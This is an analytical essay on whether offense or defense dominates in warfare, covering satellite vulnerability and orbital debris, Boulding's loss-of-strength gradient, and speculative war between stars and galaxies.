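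Thiele and colleagues measure a more immediate danger with their CRASH Clock, which estimates the average time before two tracked objects in low orbit would pass close enough for a possible collision if all maneuvers stopped. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported the first published value, 2.8 days for June 2025. Thiele and colleagues revised it to 5.5 days after comments from other researchers. The clock fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 2.5 days by May 4, 2026.

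The clock's value depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The main version counts any two satellites passing within 10 meters of each other. Using 4.8 meters instead, a distance based on the satellites' average area, raises the June 2025 value to 23 days. The clock does not measure how close a cascade is.

Satellites in low orbit depend on active control to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. If the expected time to a possible collision is 2.5 days once maneuvers stop, a single day without them would bring a 33% chance of a possible collision. A solar storm or a cyberattack could interrupt control, so a cyberattack might cause a collision without a missile.

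### The dispute over offense dominance

In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman, a US Space Force major, argues that attack has a growing advantage in orbit. Goodman notes that the 2008 shoot-down cost $40–60 million and destroyed a satellite worth hundreds of millions, a cost ratio of about 1:4 by a cautious estimate. The latest type of GPS satellite costs about $497 million, and the system needs at least 24 satellites. A $420 radio can jam a drone's GPS receiver at close range, and a more powerful jammer might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

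Comparing the cost of a GPS jammer with the cost of the whole satellite system is unfair because the jammer's effect is local. A jammer near a battlefield does not damage the satellites or affect receivers on another continent. A fair comparison would be between the cost of the jammer and the cost of keeping navigation available in the same area, for instance with better antennas.

Goodman also argues that cheaper launches and better tracking help the attacker. Launch prices fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018, which makes it easier to deploy weapons. But cheaper launches also make it easier to replace lost satellites, and better tracking can warn a satellite's owner of an attack. Goodman replies that rivals cannot know whether extra launch capacity is for replacements or for weapons. This uncertainty may well make war more likely, but it doesn't make attack cheaper than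 defense.

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues from military theory that the advantages of defense on land mostly disappear in orbit. On land, a defender can hide, fortify a position and stay close to its supplies, while an advancing attacker gradually loses strength. Kleitz therefore recommends a "parallel offensive", an immediate and coordinated counterattack. This might deter the enemy or destroy its remaining weapons, but it would not save the satellites already under attack.

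Townsend, a US Army officer, agrees that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend but calls the general belief that offense dominates a misperception. Most satellites serve the military by gathering or transmitting information, and another satellite can often take over. He judges that the balance strongly favors offense for a single satellite, is roughly neutral for a constellation, and slightly favors defense for a country's overall access to space.

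These are judgments rather than measurements. The last also assumes the country can keep buying services from commercial satellites, some owned by neutral countries. Missile-warning satellites are an exception, because no commercial system can replace them. Their main protection is that an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Part of the dispute is about what "offense-dominant" means. Goodman uses the term for an environment where attack is easier than usual, even if it is not easier than defense. By that definition, Goodman and Townsend could both be right about the same constellation.

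### What large constellations change

Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* also uses the 2008 shoot-down, to argue that defense has the advantage. It puts the cost of the type of missile used at $9.5 million. At the time of writing, Starlink had 3,271 satellites, which cost about $1.84 million each to build and launch. If Starlink replaces each lost satellite, the attacker must spend about five times as much as the defender.

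Goodman and Van Son reach opposite conclusions mainly because they chose different targets. If each shot cost $50 million, the middle of Goodman's range, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's would be about 27 for Starlink. However, Van Son's satellite prices are several years old, and a country that mass-produced small interceptors could pay much less for each.

Ukraine has provided the best wartime evidence. On the morning of Russia's invasion in February 2022, a Russian cyberattack disrupted Ukrainian communications. Two days later, Ukraine's deputy prime minister publicly asked SpaceX for Starlink, and the company switched it on. Ukraine eventually received some 25,000 terminals. Russian forces jammed the signals and attacked the network's computers, causing some local outages, but SpaceX often changed its software within hours and the service largely kept working.

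This is good evidence that a large constellation can withstand jamming, at least when a capable company operates it. It is weaker evidence that one can withstand missiles, because Russia did not try to shoot the satellites down. There are also fewer ground stations, data networks and launch sites than satellites, and they may be easier to attack. According to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Russia, Iran and others now use jamming and false navigation signals on a large scale.

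Large constellations probably make a first strike less attractive between two countries that depend equally on satellites. Neither can disable the other's network quickly, and both would suffer from the debris. But a country that depends less on satellites and cannot afford thousands of missiles may consider a weapon that ruins the orbit for everyone, because it would lose much less than its rival.

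Two sides with equal technology may not depend equally on satellites. In a war over Taiwan, China could use radios, cables and aircraft near its own coast, while American forces would be far from home and would need satellites more. China could therefore be more willing to make the orbit unusable, even if both sides had equal weapons.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon is the most plausible way to disable a whole constellation at once. The blast would do little of the damage, because there is no air to carry a shock wave and the satellites are far apart. On average, there are only about 0.2 satellites within 100 kilometers of a point in Starlink's densest layer. X-rays from the explosion could damage satellites much farther away, but only those in its direct line of sight.

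The longer-lasting effect of a nuclear explosion in space comes from the electrons it releases. The Earth's magnetic field traps them, and satellites pass through them on every orbit until the accumulated radiation ruins their electronics. In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The radiation disabled at least six satellites over the following months, a large share of the few then in orbit.

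Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, warns that one explosion could disable nearly every satellite in low orbit, within a week according to one passage and a month according to another. Thousands of uncontrolled satellites would then start to collide. The radiation could remain dangerous to new satellites for about a year and a half, though experimental radio transmitters might shorten this to several months by driving the trapped particles into the atmosphere.

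Garretson points out that any country with a fission bomb and a medium-range missile or small rocket could carry out a nuclear attack on satellites, and that North Korea would suffer little from the loss of satellites. Replacing even a minimum set of American military satellites would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Garretson has a reason to emphasize the danger, because he advocates building industry on the Moon as the long-term answer, but the physical mechanism of the attack does not depend on his proposal.

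In 2024, American officials said Russia was working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Some press reports said Russia had already put one in orbit, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) refers to Russia's work on such a capability. According to Garretson, inspectors would find it hard to confirm that a satellite carried a warhead, so the uncertainty may last.

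Satellites in higher orbits, such as those used for GPS, would survive an explosion at a lower altitude much better. A defender could also harden satellites against radiation, keep replacements ready or use aircraft for some tasks. These measures would help it recover, but they could not keep the affected orbit usable for ordinary satellites in the meantime.

### Destroying, denying and controlling

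An attacker who wants to use low orbit while keeping a rival out must disable the rival's satellites without creating much debris, then keep the rival from replacing them. This is much harder than ruining the orbit for everyone.

| Attacker's aim | Likely means | Balance today |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy one large satellite | One or a few missiles | Well below 1 |
| Shut down a large constellation without ruining the orbit | Thousands of interceptors, or attacks on ground stations | Probably above 1 |
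| Deny low orbit to everyone | One nuclear explosion | Far below 1 |
| Use low orbit and exclude an equal rival | Continual attacks on satellites and launches | Probably above 1 |

The first side to put weapons in orbit may find it easier to control access to orbit. A rocket carrying satellites burns for about eight and a half minutes, longer than a missile does, which gives orbital interceptors more time to reach it. By the formula for such interceptors, a fleet of about 100 could keep one within reach of any single launch if they fired without delay. Ten simultaneous launches would require about 1,000. But the interceptors would also be satellites, and the rival could shoot at them from the ground.

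Debris could also serve as a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Suppose an attacker spread about 5 tonnes of aluminum pellets, each a centimeter across, evenly between altitudes of 500 and 600 kilometers. In a year, these 3.6 million pellets would hit about half of all satellites in that band the size of a current Starlink. Many hits would only pierce a solar panel, and drag would remove most of the pellets within a year or two. The attacker would have to launch more pellets to keep the band dangerous for longer, and its own satellites there would face the same risk.

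### What belongs to orbit itself

Several of the attacker's advantages come from the physics of low orbit. Satellites move so fast that small objects can destroy them, and they follow predictable paths with little time to dodge. A missile can reach them with much less energy than it took to put them in orbit. Fragments from a destroyed satellite spread around the Earth and endanger everyone's satellites, and the planet's magnetic field traps radiation that can damage them.

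The attacker's other advantages come from the defender's reliance on a few expensive satellites. These take a long time to design, carry outdated parts, and can leave a whole service down after one hit. Physical law doesn't require any of these weaknesses. Mass production, refueling in orbit and cheap launches can remove most of them, and a technologically mature civilization would have all three.

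The cost advantage of a large constellation may not last to technological maturity either. It exists today partly because an interceptor's sensors, motor and guidance cost more than a mass-produced satellite. If better manufacturing made both very cheap, energy would matter more, and putting a kilogram into orbit takes about seven times as much energy as only lifting it to the same height. A 20-kilogram interceptor would therefore use about as much energy as a 3-kilogram satellite. To protect heavier satellites, the defender would have to rely on decoys, lasers that destroy the interceptors, or higher orbits that take longer to reach.

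## Distance and terrain as help to the defender

Higher orbits are safer partly because weapons take longer to reach them. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding built a general model of how distance helps a defender, which he called the loss-of-strength gradient. *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". In this model, a state is strongest within its own borders and loses strength with every kilometer beyond them.

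### Where two strengths are equal

Let a and b be the home strengths of two states, L the distance between them, and s the strength each loses per kilometer. At a distance x from the first state, their strengths are a − sx and b − s(L − x). These are equal at

x = L/2 + (a − b)/2s

Suppose state A has a strength of 100, state B has a strength of 60, and they are 1,000 kilometers apart. If each loses 6 units of strength per 100 kilometers, they are equally strong, at 50, at a boundary 833 kilometers from A. An army from A would reach B's home with a strength of 40, too little to overcome B's 60. If better transport halves the loss to 3 units per 100 kilometers, the army arrives with 70 and wins. B is safe from A only if the gradient is steeper than the difference in their strengths divided by the distance between them, (a − b)/L, which here is 4 units per 100 kilometers. Boulding called a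 state that is safe in this sense "unconditionally viable".

If the two states are equally strong at home, their power is equal at the point halfway between them, and any loss of strength over distance, however small, keeps both safe at home. Everywhere other than that boundary, one of them is stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars who forget this loss of strength therefore misjudge relative power.

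If strength is proportional to spending, the model also gives an offense-defense balance for conquest. The attacker must set out with strength b + sL to arrive with b, so the balance is 1 + sL/b. In the example, the balance is 2 with the steeper gradient and 1.5 with the gentler one.

An attacker can also base its forces closer to the defender. Demarest, Welch and Bartles note in *Risk Distance* (2016) that Boulding thought the United States would gain more from placing forces in Europe than from enlarging its forces overall. With the steeper gradient, A would need a home strength above 120 to conquer B. It could instead station 95 of its 100 units at a base 500 kilometers from B, and they would arrive with a strength of 65.

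In *War Without Pain, and Other Models* (1963), a review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling objected that the model contains no uncertainty. An offensive that loses momentum deep in enemy territory often ends in a retreat, while the model predicts a stable frontier. Schelling also doubted that a model with only two countries could explain how the Americans won their independence. Strength is also hard to measure, and Pickering reports that by 1989 Boulding considered measuring it "virtually impossible".

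### Why armies weaken as they travel

Transport uses up part of what it carries. A packhorse with a load of 100 kilograms eats about 10 kilograms of fodder a day. If it walks 30 kilometers a day and cannot graze, a round trip to an army 150 kilometers away uses up the whole load. A truck carrying 20 tonnes burns about 100 kilograms of diesel on the same trip, equal to half a percent of its load by weight.

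Travel also takes time, which the defender can use to prepare. A cargo ship moving at 25 knots takes two weeks to cover 16,000 kilometers. Forces in transit are also exposed to attack. A convoy that loses 1% of its remaining trucks every 100 kilometers still has 90% of them after 1,000 kilometers, while one that loses 10% has only 35%.

In 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, the political scientists Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke argue that distance also has human effects, reducing how much an attacker cares about a war and how much it knows. The United States could send enormous forces to Vietnam, but its public cared less about the outcome than the Vietnamese did. In Korea in 1950, American commanders missed the signs that China was about to intervene. Allies and bases near the fighting can reduce all these effects of distance, but a defender at home usually starts with better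 local knowledge.

In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the idea that military strength simply declines with distance. He reported that the United States could deliver four times as much to the border of Thailand and Laos from 13,700 kilometers away as China could from 720 kilometers. Moving the Korean War another 3,200 kilometers from America would have added less than 0.3% to its annual cost. Long-distance transport was cheap, particularly by sea. The bottlenecks were local ports, railways, roads and terrain, which could favor either side.

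These figures show that kilometers are a poor measure of distance. Schelling suggested measuring it in transport costs instead, and by that measure the Thai border was closer to the United States than to China. But no enemy was sinking many American supply ships on the way to Korea. Against a rival with equal technology, the long journey could be much more expensive.

Evidence from wars is mixed. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) examines three wars in which an outmatched power won or forced a stalemate, including Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, and argues that the difficulty of projecting power was decisive. It covers only wars in which the weaker side did well, so it cannot show how often distance saves a weaker side. Pickering used a much larger sample of 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1946 and 2001 and found that distance remains significantly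 related to war. But neighbors also have more to fight about, so this relationship does not measure only the strength that states lose over distance.

### Water and difficult ground

The political scientist John Mearsheimer calls the difficulty of sending armies across the sea to conquer another great power "the stopping power of water." He uses it to explain why neither Britain nor the United States, when at its strongest, tried to conquer the great powers of Europe and Asia.

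Wohlstetter's finding that water is the cheaper route applies to supply ships, which unload at friendly ports. An invasion fleet has to land where the defender is trying to stop it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, adds that the money that would buy rifles for two soldiers on land may equip only one marine, who needs a boat as well as a rifle.

Blagden argues that geography affects the balance only in combination with technology. Aircraft carriers made it easier to attack across an ocean, and anti-ship missiles have made it harder again. In 1940 Germany defeated the British army in France but could not follow it across the English Channel, because German forces did not control the sea or the air. The Allies later postponed their landing from 1942 to 1944, despite having far greater resources than Germany, because landing craft of the time were so vulnerable to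 rough seas and coastal defenses.

The same combination matters on land. Jungle hid Vietnamese fighters from American forces, though thermal cameras might have made it less useful. Tanks became practical in deserts once their engines had good sand filters. Germany postponed its invasion of the Soviet Union from mid-May to late June 1941, a delay Blagden attributes largely to heavy spring rain. The two countries' resources barely changed in those weeks, but the ground became firm enough for tanks.

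A technologically mature attacker could probably cross mud, jungle and ocean easily, so these obstacles would protect the defender only as far as they delayed or exposed the attacker. Gravity is harder to overcome. Launching a kilogram out of the Moon's gravity takes at least 2.8 million joules, compared with 63 million for the Earth's. If two equal rivals lived on the Earth and the Moon, the one on the Earth would need about 22 times as much energy to launch the same projectile at the other, however intelligent it was.

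### Whether missiles abolish distance

Boulding came to doubt that distance still offered much protection. In *The Meaning of the 20th Century*, as quoted by Military Wiki, he described a "military revolution" in which moving armed forces had become much cheaper and projectiles could fly much farther. Boulding (1986), in *The Economics And The Noneconomics Of The World War Industry*, concluded that nuclear weapons and long-range missiles had made national defense essentially obsolete.

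At long range, extra distance does little to protect a defender from destruction by missiles. Ignoring air drag and the Earth's rotation, a missile needs a launch speed of about 3.0 kilometers per second to fly 1,000 kilometers, 7.2 to fly 10,000, and 7.9 to fly 20,000, which is as far apart as two places on Earth can be. Doubling the range from 10,000 to 20,000 kilometers therefore takes only about 21% more energy, and the warhead explodes with the same force wherever it lands.

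Boulding also thought that projectiles are harder to aim at longer range. Modern guidance has mostly solved this problem on Earth, but targeting lag makes it a problem again in space.

Taking and holding territory requires much more transport than a nuclear attack. If each soldier in an occupying army of 100,000 uses 50 kilograms of supplies a day, the army needs 1.8 million tonnes a year for as long as it stays. An attacker with 500 nuclear warheads of 300 kilograms each has to deliver 150 tonnes, and only once.

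Taiwan is only about 160 kilometers from mainland China, so missiles can reach it within minutes, but an invasion fleet would have to cross the strait under fire. Porter (2015), in *The Global Village Myth*, concludes that the strategic distance is vast even though the geographic distance is small. The kinds of weapons that threaten an invasion fleet also help China against the United States, which is more than 11,000 kilometers away. Hulme and Gartzke report that an American admiral judged China to be roughly as powerful as the United States near China's own shores, despite having weaker forces overall. They also note that experts disagree about how well such weapons would keep American forces away.

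Cheaper transport changes what states attempt. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) analyzed military disputes from 1870 to 2000 and found that states use force farther away and more often as the cost of doing so falls. Distance hinders conquest less than it once did, but it still hinders conquest more than destruction.

### The cost of stopping in space

In space, a craft can coast without using fuel, so the propellant it needs depends on its speed and hardly at all on distance. The rocket equation gives the craft's starting mass divided by its final mass:

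m_start / m_end = e^(Δv / v_e)

Δv is the total change in velocity, and v_e is the exhaust speed. A projectile only has to speed up, but an invader also has to slow down on arrival, which doubles Δv and therefore squares the mass ratio.

Suppose a technologically mature attacker has a rocket whose exhaust moves at 3% of the speed of light, and wants to send 1,000 tonnes to another star at 10% of the speed of light. If the cargo only has to hit something, the rocket's starting mass is about 28,000 tonnes. If it has to stop, the starting mass is about 800,000 tonnes. With that larger starting mass, the attacker could instead launch about 28,000 tonnes of projectiles.

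A more distant target makes an invader either travel longer or carry more propellant. A journey of 10 light-years takes 100 years at 10% of the speed of light and 200 years at 5%. At 5%, the mass ratio is only about 5 if the craft doesn't stop at its destination and 28 if it does. Traveling twice as far in the same time requires twice the speed, which squares the mass ratio. An invader can therefore save propellant by moving slowly, but this gives the defender longer to build up its forces.

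A ship can also brake without a rocket by using a light sail, which slows it with light from the destination star. A sail with a mass of 0.1 grams per square meter, including its cargo, could lose about 700 kilometers per second by approaching a star like the Sun to a twentieth of the Earth–Sun distance. That is less than 0.25% of the speed of light, so light alone would not stop the faster ship unless its sail and cargo had far less mass per square meter. At 0.1 grams per square meter, a 1,000-tonne ship would already need a sail 100 kilometers wide.

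A magnetic sail works at higher speeds. Its large loop of superconducting wire creates a magnetic field that pushes against charged particles in the thin gas between the stars. A 1,000-tonne ship, including the loop, would slow from 10% to 1% of the speed of light in about 18 years if the gas contained 0.1 protons per cubic centimeter and the field produced as much drag as a disc 1,000 kilometers in radius. The ship could then stop with a small rocket. The table shows the mass ratios for a cruising speed of 10% of the speed of light, including launches by a laser at home, which need no propellant.

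| Method of launch | Hits the target without stopping | Stops with a rocket | Stops with a magnetic sail and a small rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 28 | 800 | 40 |
| Laser at home | 1 | 28 | 1.4 |

The squared mass ratio is therefore a limit on rockets, and an attacker can avoid most of it by using a magnetic sail. But the sail would slow the invader so much that it would take 18 years to cross the last half light-year before its final braking, while a projectile at full speed would take less than five. The defender would have more time to find the ship and shoot at it.

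### Conquest after a long journey

Physical law makes conquering a distant target harder than destroying it. At 10% of the speed of light, every kilogram carries as much kinetic energy as about 110 kilotons of TNT. A projectile can deliver all of that energy to the target, but an invader has to shed it and still have working machinery. This would be true for any invasion, including one between galaxies.

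How much distance adds to the resources needed for conquest depends on engineering. A mature invader would not need to bring an army or a constant flow of supplies if it could send a small factory that built weapons from local asteroids. With a mass ratio of 800, a one-tonne factory would need a rocket of only 800 tonnes, which is tiny for a civilization with a Dyson swarm. But the factory would arrive with almost no strength, and an equal rival might have the industry of an entire star to use against it. The defender could destroy the factory before it grew. The loss-of-strength gradient would then be very steep, even though transport took few resources.

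An attacker may also be able to conquer a distant rival without landing. Japan surrendered in 1945 after American nuclear attacks and a Soviet declaration of war, before any invasion of its main islands. If missiles or beams can destroy a civilization from far away, the threat of using them may make it obey. Distance then protects the defender's independence only if the defender can survive the attack or strike back afterward.

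## War between stars and between galaxies

Millidge's November 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, is the fullest study of whether a defender could survive bombardment from very far away. He imagines a war between two mature civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, whose resources differ by less than a factor of ten. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy to destroy a prepared defender than the defender would need to survive. The offense-defense balance for that aim would be well above 1, and the attacker would use up more resources in the war than it could gain by settling the ruined galaxy.

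### How the attack would go

An attacker would begin with beams, because they arrive without warning. A galaxy's combined lasers, at 10³⁵ watts, could break up about 450 planets like Earth per second if they could switch targets instantly. At that rate, they could destroy one such planet around each of 100 billion stars in about seven years.

The attacker would need guided relativistic projectiles to hit habitats that move at random. Millidge suggests having the projectiles survey the defender's galaxy during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight, then split into many small warheads. Launching them would take little of the energy available to a galaxy. A trillion projectiles of 1,000 kilograms each, at 0.9 times the speed of light, carry about as much energy as the lasers emit in one millisecond.

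Millidge proposes that the beams and projectiles arrive together to overwhelm the defender's sensors and lasers. But the attacker would have to launch the projectiles 278,000 years before firing the beams, and light from the launch would reach the defender 278,000 years before the attack. If the attacker fires everything at once, the defender has the same 278,000 years to rebuild between the arrival of the beams and that of the projectiles. The attacker can avoid this tradeoff only by hiding the launch, which Millidge thinks is possible amid a galaxy's ordinary industrial activity.

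### Finding projectiles between galaxies

A projectile is much harder to see between galaxies than inside one. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) puts the density of intergalactic gas at about a ten-millionth of that between the stars. A sphere 10 meters across moving at 0.9 times the speed of light would glow at about 850 kelvin inside a galaxy, but between galaxies it would stay near 15 kelvin and emit about one watt. Millidge therefore proposes radar and sensor outposts up to millions of light-years from home. An outpost that spots the projectile 100,000 light-years from home gives the defender about 11,000 years of warning.

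He also suggests spreading dust along likely routes. At this speed, hitting a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that dust may limit how fast any probe can safely travel. A screen with one such grain per square meter and a radius of one light-second would need about 280 million tonnes of dust, the mass of an asteroid 600 meters across. A screen as wide as the Milky Way would need about 350,000 times the mass of the Sun, so dust is practical for guarding a planet but not a galaxy.

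### Pushing a projectile off course

A defender can make a projectile miss with a small sideways push, without destroying it. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram projectile at 0.9 times the speed of light first becomes visible one light-hour away. When that light arrives, the projectile is 400 seconds from impact. A beam fired immediately meets it about 190 seconds later, which leaves 210 seconds of flight. To miss by 100 kilometers, the projectile needs a sideways speed of about 475 meters per second.

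Light with energy E carries momentum E/c. If a well-placed station shone its laser on the projectile from the side, and the projectile absorbed the light, the push would take

E = γmvc ≈ 2.29 × 1,000 kg × 475 m/s × 3 × 10⁸ m/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ J

Here v is the sideways speed, and γ is the Lorentz factor for the projectile's forward motion. The projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, more than 350,000 times as much.

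In practice, the defender could use far less light. Absorbing 3 × 10¹⁴ joules would vaporize a carbon projectile thousands of times over. If the laser instead boiled off a tenth of the projectile's mass from one side, and the vapor left at 10 kilometers per second, the recoil would provide the same push with about 10¹⁰ joules.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that deflection requires a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to give a billion-kilogram projectile a sideways speed of 25 meters per second. That speed assumes 4,000 seconds for the push, which ignores the time light takes to reach the defender and return. With 210 seconds, light pressure would need about 3 × 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the defender's energy advantage is as large as before.

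### Steering, swarms and late detection

These figures assume that the projectile flies straight. If it can steer, the defender may not know where to aim. A projectile at 0.9 times the speed of light moves almost as fast as the light that reveals it, so it travels a long way before a beam can reach it. Suppose a station at distance b hits the projectile as it passes directly to one side. The information the station used to aim is then

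2b / c(1 − v²/c²)

old, where v is now the projectile's forward speed. This comes to about 10.5 seconds for every light-second of distance. At 190 light-seconds, the information is 2,000 seconds old. A projectile that can change its sideways speed by 10 meters per second could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its predicted position, and the defender would have to flood that whole area with light.

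The table shows the energy this would take if the light has to boil off a tenth of the projectile wherever it is.

| Possible change in sideways speed | Station 190 light-seconds away | Station 10 light-seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter per second | 2 × 10¹⁷ J | 5 × 10¹⁴ J |
| 10 meters per second | 2 × 10¹⁹ J | 5 × 10¹⁶ J |
| 100 meters per second | 2 × 10²¹ J | 5 × 10¹⁸ J |

To cancel the defender's advantage in energy, the projectile would need to be able to change its speed by 25 meters per second against the distant station and by almost 500 against the near one. The defender would need about 1,700 stations in a shell around the target to have one within 10 light-seconds of every possible path. For a civilization with a Dyson swarm, that would be a small project if it wanted to guard one planet, but a large one if it wanted to guard billions of separate habitats.

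Late detection also helps the attacker. If the projectile first becomes visible one light-minute away, the defender has a sixtieth of the time it would have at one light-hour and must push the projectile sideways at about 28 kilometers per second. The projectile would boil away before its own vapor could push it that fast, so the defender would have to vaporize it early enough for the debris to spread out.

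Splitting the projectile makes it harder to see. A one-gram fragment still carries 28 kilotons of energy but has a ten-thousandth of the whole projectile's surface area. A telescope that can detect the whole projectile from one light-hour away can detect the fragment from only 36 light-seconds away, which gives four seconds of warning before impact.

The attacker can also choose when its projectiles arrive. Millidge thinks that lasers around a star could plausibly handle hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. A trillion projectiles spread evenly over a million years would arrive about once every 30 seconds. If they all reached the same star within an hour, about 280 million would arrive every second. The defender's advantage in energy would not help if it had too few sensors and lasers in the right place.

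### Invasion ships

Ships that carry an invasion force have to brake. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that braking would reveal them to the defender, because a rocket slows down by firing its exhaust toward its destination. A large fleet might have to brake for thousands of years.

A magnetic sail has no exhaust, but it still gives off energy. A 1,000-tonne ship that slows from 10% to 1% of the speed of light in 18 years loses kinetic energy at an average rate of about 800 billion watts. If 1% of that became near-infrared light, a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide and one light-year away would collect nearly 30 million photons per second.

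Millidge therefore expects an invasion only after long bombardment has damaged the defender's sensors. The invaders would be small self-replicating machines that hide in ruined regions and build weapons from the debris. From inside the galaxy, they could aim beams using much more recent information than attackers in Andromeda would have. A one-tonne machine that doubled its mass every year could match the mass of Jupiter after 81 years if nothing stopped it. The defender would have to find each machine within decades, so it would need sensors throughout its territory even while under attack.

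### Hidden hunter probes

An attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by placing probes near its targets before anybody there could notice. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) uses game theory to analyze this "deadly probes" scenario, in which an early civilization spreads self-replicating probes that destroy later civilizations.

At 1% of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, a short time compared with the age of the Earth. If it then switched itself off in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, it would be about as cold as the objects around it. A beam fired at the Earth from there would have a targeting lag of about 11 hours, so even a moving habitat would have much less protection than it would against a beam from another star.

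The probes would have to keep to their purpose for billions of years. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) uses equations that ecologists apply to animals to examine what might happen if copying errors turned some probes into predators that consumed the others. A mature civilization could make such errors rare by having probes compare many copies of their instructions.

Wiblin takes the Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby. That survival is stronger evidence against probes in the Solar System programmed to attack any inhabited planet, since life here has been detectable for hundreds of millions of years. Probes that attack only once they detect advanced technology would have had much less time to react.

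Hunter probes are most useful against civilizations that have not yet matured. Against an equal, a newly arriving probe would have to brake within range of the defender's telescopes, and one already hidden in the system would risk discovery as the defender mined asteroids and comets.

### What dispersal costs

In Millidge's scenario, the defender has to disperse into billions of mobile habitats before the war, because beams arrive without warning. Each habitat would carry its own hydrogen for fusion. A one-kilometer habitat that emits 1.4 billion watts of heat needs about 72 kilograms of hydrogen a year, so a billion-year reserve would weigh 72 million tonnes, 72 times the mass of a million-tonne habitat. With this added mass, the slow movements that protect against attack from another galaxy would still be easy, but quick ones would take far more propellant.

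A mass of hydrogen equal to Jupiter's would supply 26 quadrillion of these habitats for a billion years. Lifting that much gas off the Sun would take at least 30,000 years of the Sun's total output, while dismantling Jupiter would take about two centuries of that output. Two centuries is short compared with 2.5 million years, but a civilization threatened from a neighboring star might not have that long.

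Dispersal also slows communication. A question and its answer take 67 microseconds between computers 10 kilometers apart and two years between habitats one light-year apart, about a trillion times as long. Millidge expects dense clusters to support faster and more powerful minds, so a cautious civilization would have to give up such minds or put them at risk. He proposes sheltering some critical structures behind a black hole, but *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out that the hole's gravity would focus light behind it, which could make the attack worse.

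A civilization may not want to scatter its people. If it values its planets for their own sake, scattering does not protect them, and an attacker with the power of a star can still destroy a planet easily.

### First strikes and retaliation

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that war in space strongly rewards whoever strikes first. Gwern lists four conditions that favor a surprise attack: it can come from many places at once, it is devastating, and the victim can neither block it nor see it in time to respond. Gwern thinks asteroids, comets or small moons used as weapons against planets would meet all four even better than nuclear missiles do.

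The threat of retaliation might not prevent such attacks, because the victim might not know whom to blame. Scientists can trace a nuclear bomb by the isotopes it leaves behind, but a comet pushed out of the victim's own Kuiper Belt would carry no such signature. An attacker could also steal a comet from one rival to throw at another. Gwern considers leaving hidden fleets in deep space that would take revenge if signals from home stopped, but they might attack the wrong civilization.

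This argument is strongest for slow objects from the victim's own system, but those take a long time to arrive. A comet would take about 46 years to fall to Earth from 40 times the Earth–Sun distance, which gives a mature defender plenty of time to push it aside. Beams arrive without warning, but their light shows the direction they came from.

Gwern concedes that a network of telescopes with a massive laser would beat any plausible attacking fleet. An asteroid might be harder to stop, because it could carry buried lasers that shoot at the defenses. The asteroid's lasers would only have to delay the defender until impact, while the defender would have to overcome them completely. Gwern doesn't claim to know which side would win, but assumes the worse outcome for the rest of the argument.

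Deterrence is also weaker over long distances because retaliation takes so long to arrive. If an attacker fires a beam at a target 10 light-years away, retaliation cannot reach it for at least 20 years. Between Andromeda and the Milky Way, the delay would be five million years. In that time the attacker could move its people and most of its industry, so the second strike would hit mainly stars and planets. Millidge still recommends keeping a second strike to make war more damaging for an attacker. But dispersal protects a civilization against retaliation as well as attack, so a second strike would deter a dispersed attacker less.

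A first strike is also less useful against a dispersed rival, because it destroys the fixed targets but leaves the rival alert and with most of its strength intact. Gwern's conclusion therefore fits two civilizations that live on planets much better than two that do not.

### When one side is larger

Neighboring galaxies may have very different resources. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* notes that Andromeda's central black hole is far more massive than the Milky Way's. If both were spinning as fast as possible, Andromeda's could supply about 24 times as much energy.

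An attacker with 24 times the defender's resources can overcome a defensive advantage of up to 24 to 1. The extra resources would hardly matter for projectiles that fly straight, since the defender can stop one with less than a 350,000th of the projectile's energy. They could be decisive for projectiles that steer well or that the defender detects late.

According to the same article, beams probably would not work between galaxies, even with planet-sized mirrors. But it gives the width of the resulting spot as 20 times the Earth–Sun distance, while its own formula gives 0.02 times that distance. If a civilization could direct the maximum power the article gives for Andromeda's black hole, 1.3 × 10³⁹ watts, into that smaller spot, the Earth would receive energy equal to its binding energy in less than a twentieth of a second.

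The gap would be much wider if a defender stayed on Earth while a rival settled the rest of the Solar System. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. With the remainder, the rival could build a laser whose beam covered the whole planet, or redirect a large asteroid. Under one proposed rule, a defender must mobilize enough resources to defeat any weapon that others could build from the resources it leaves unused.

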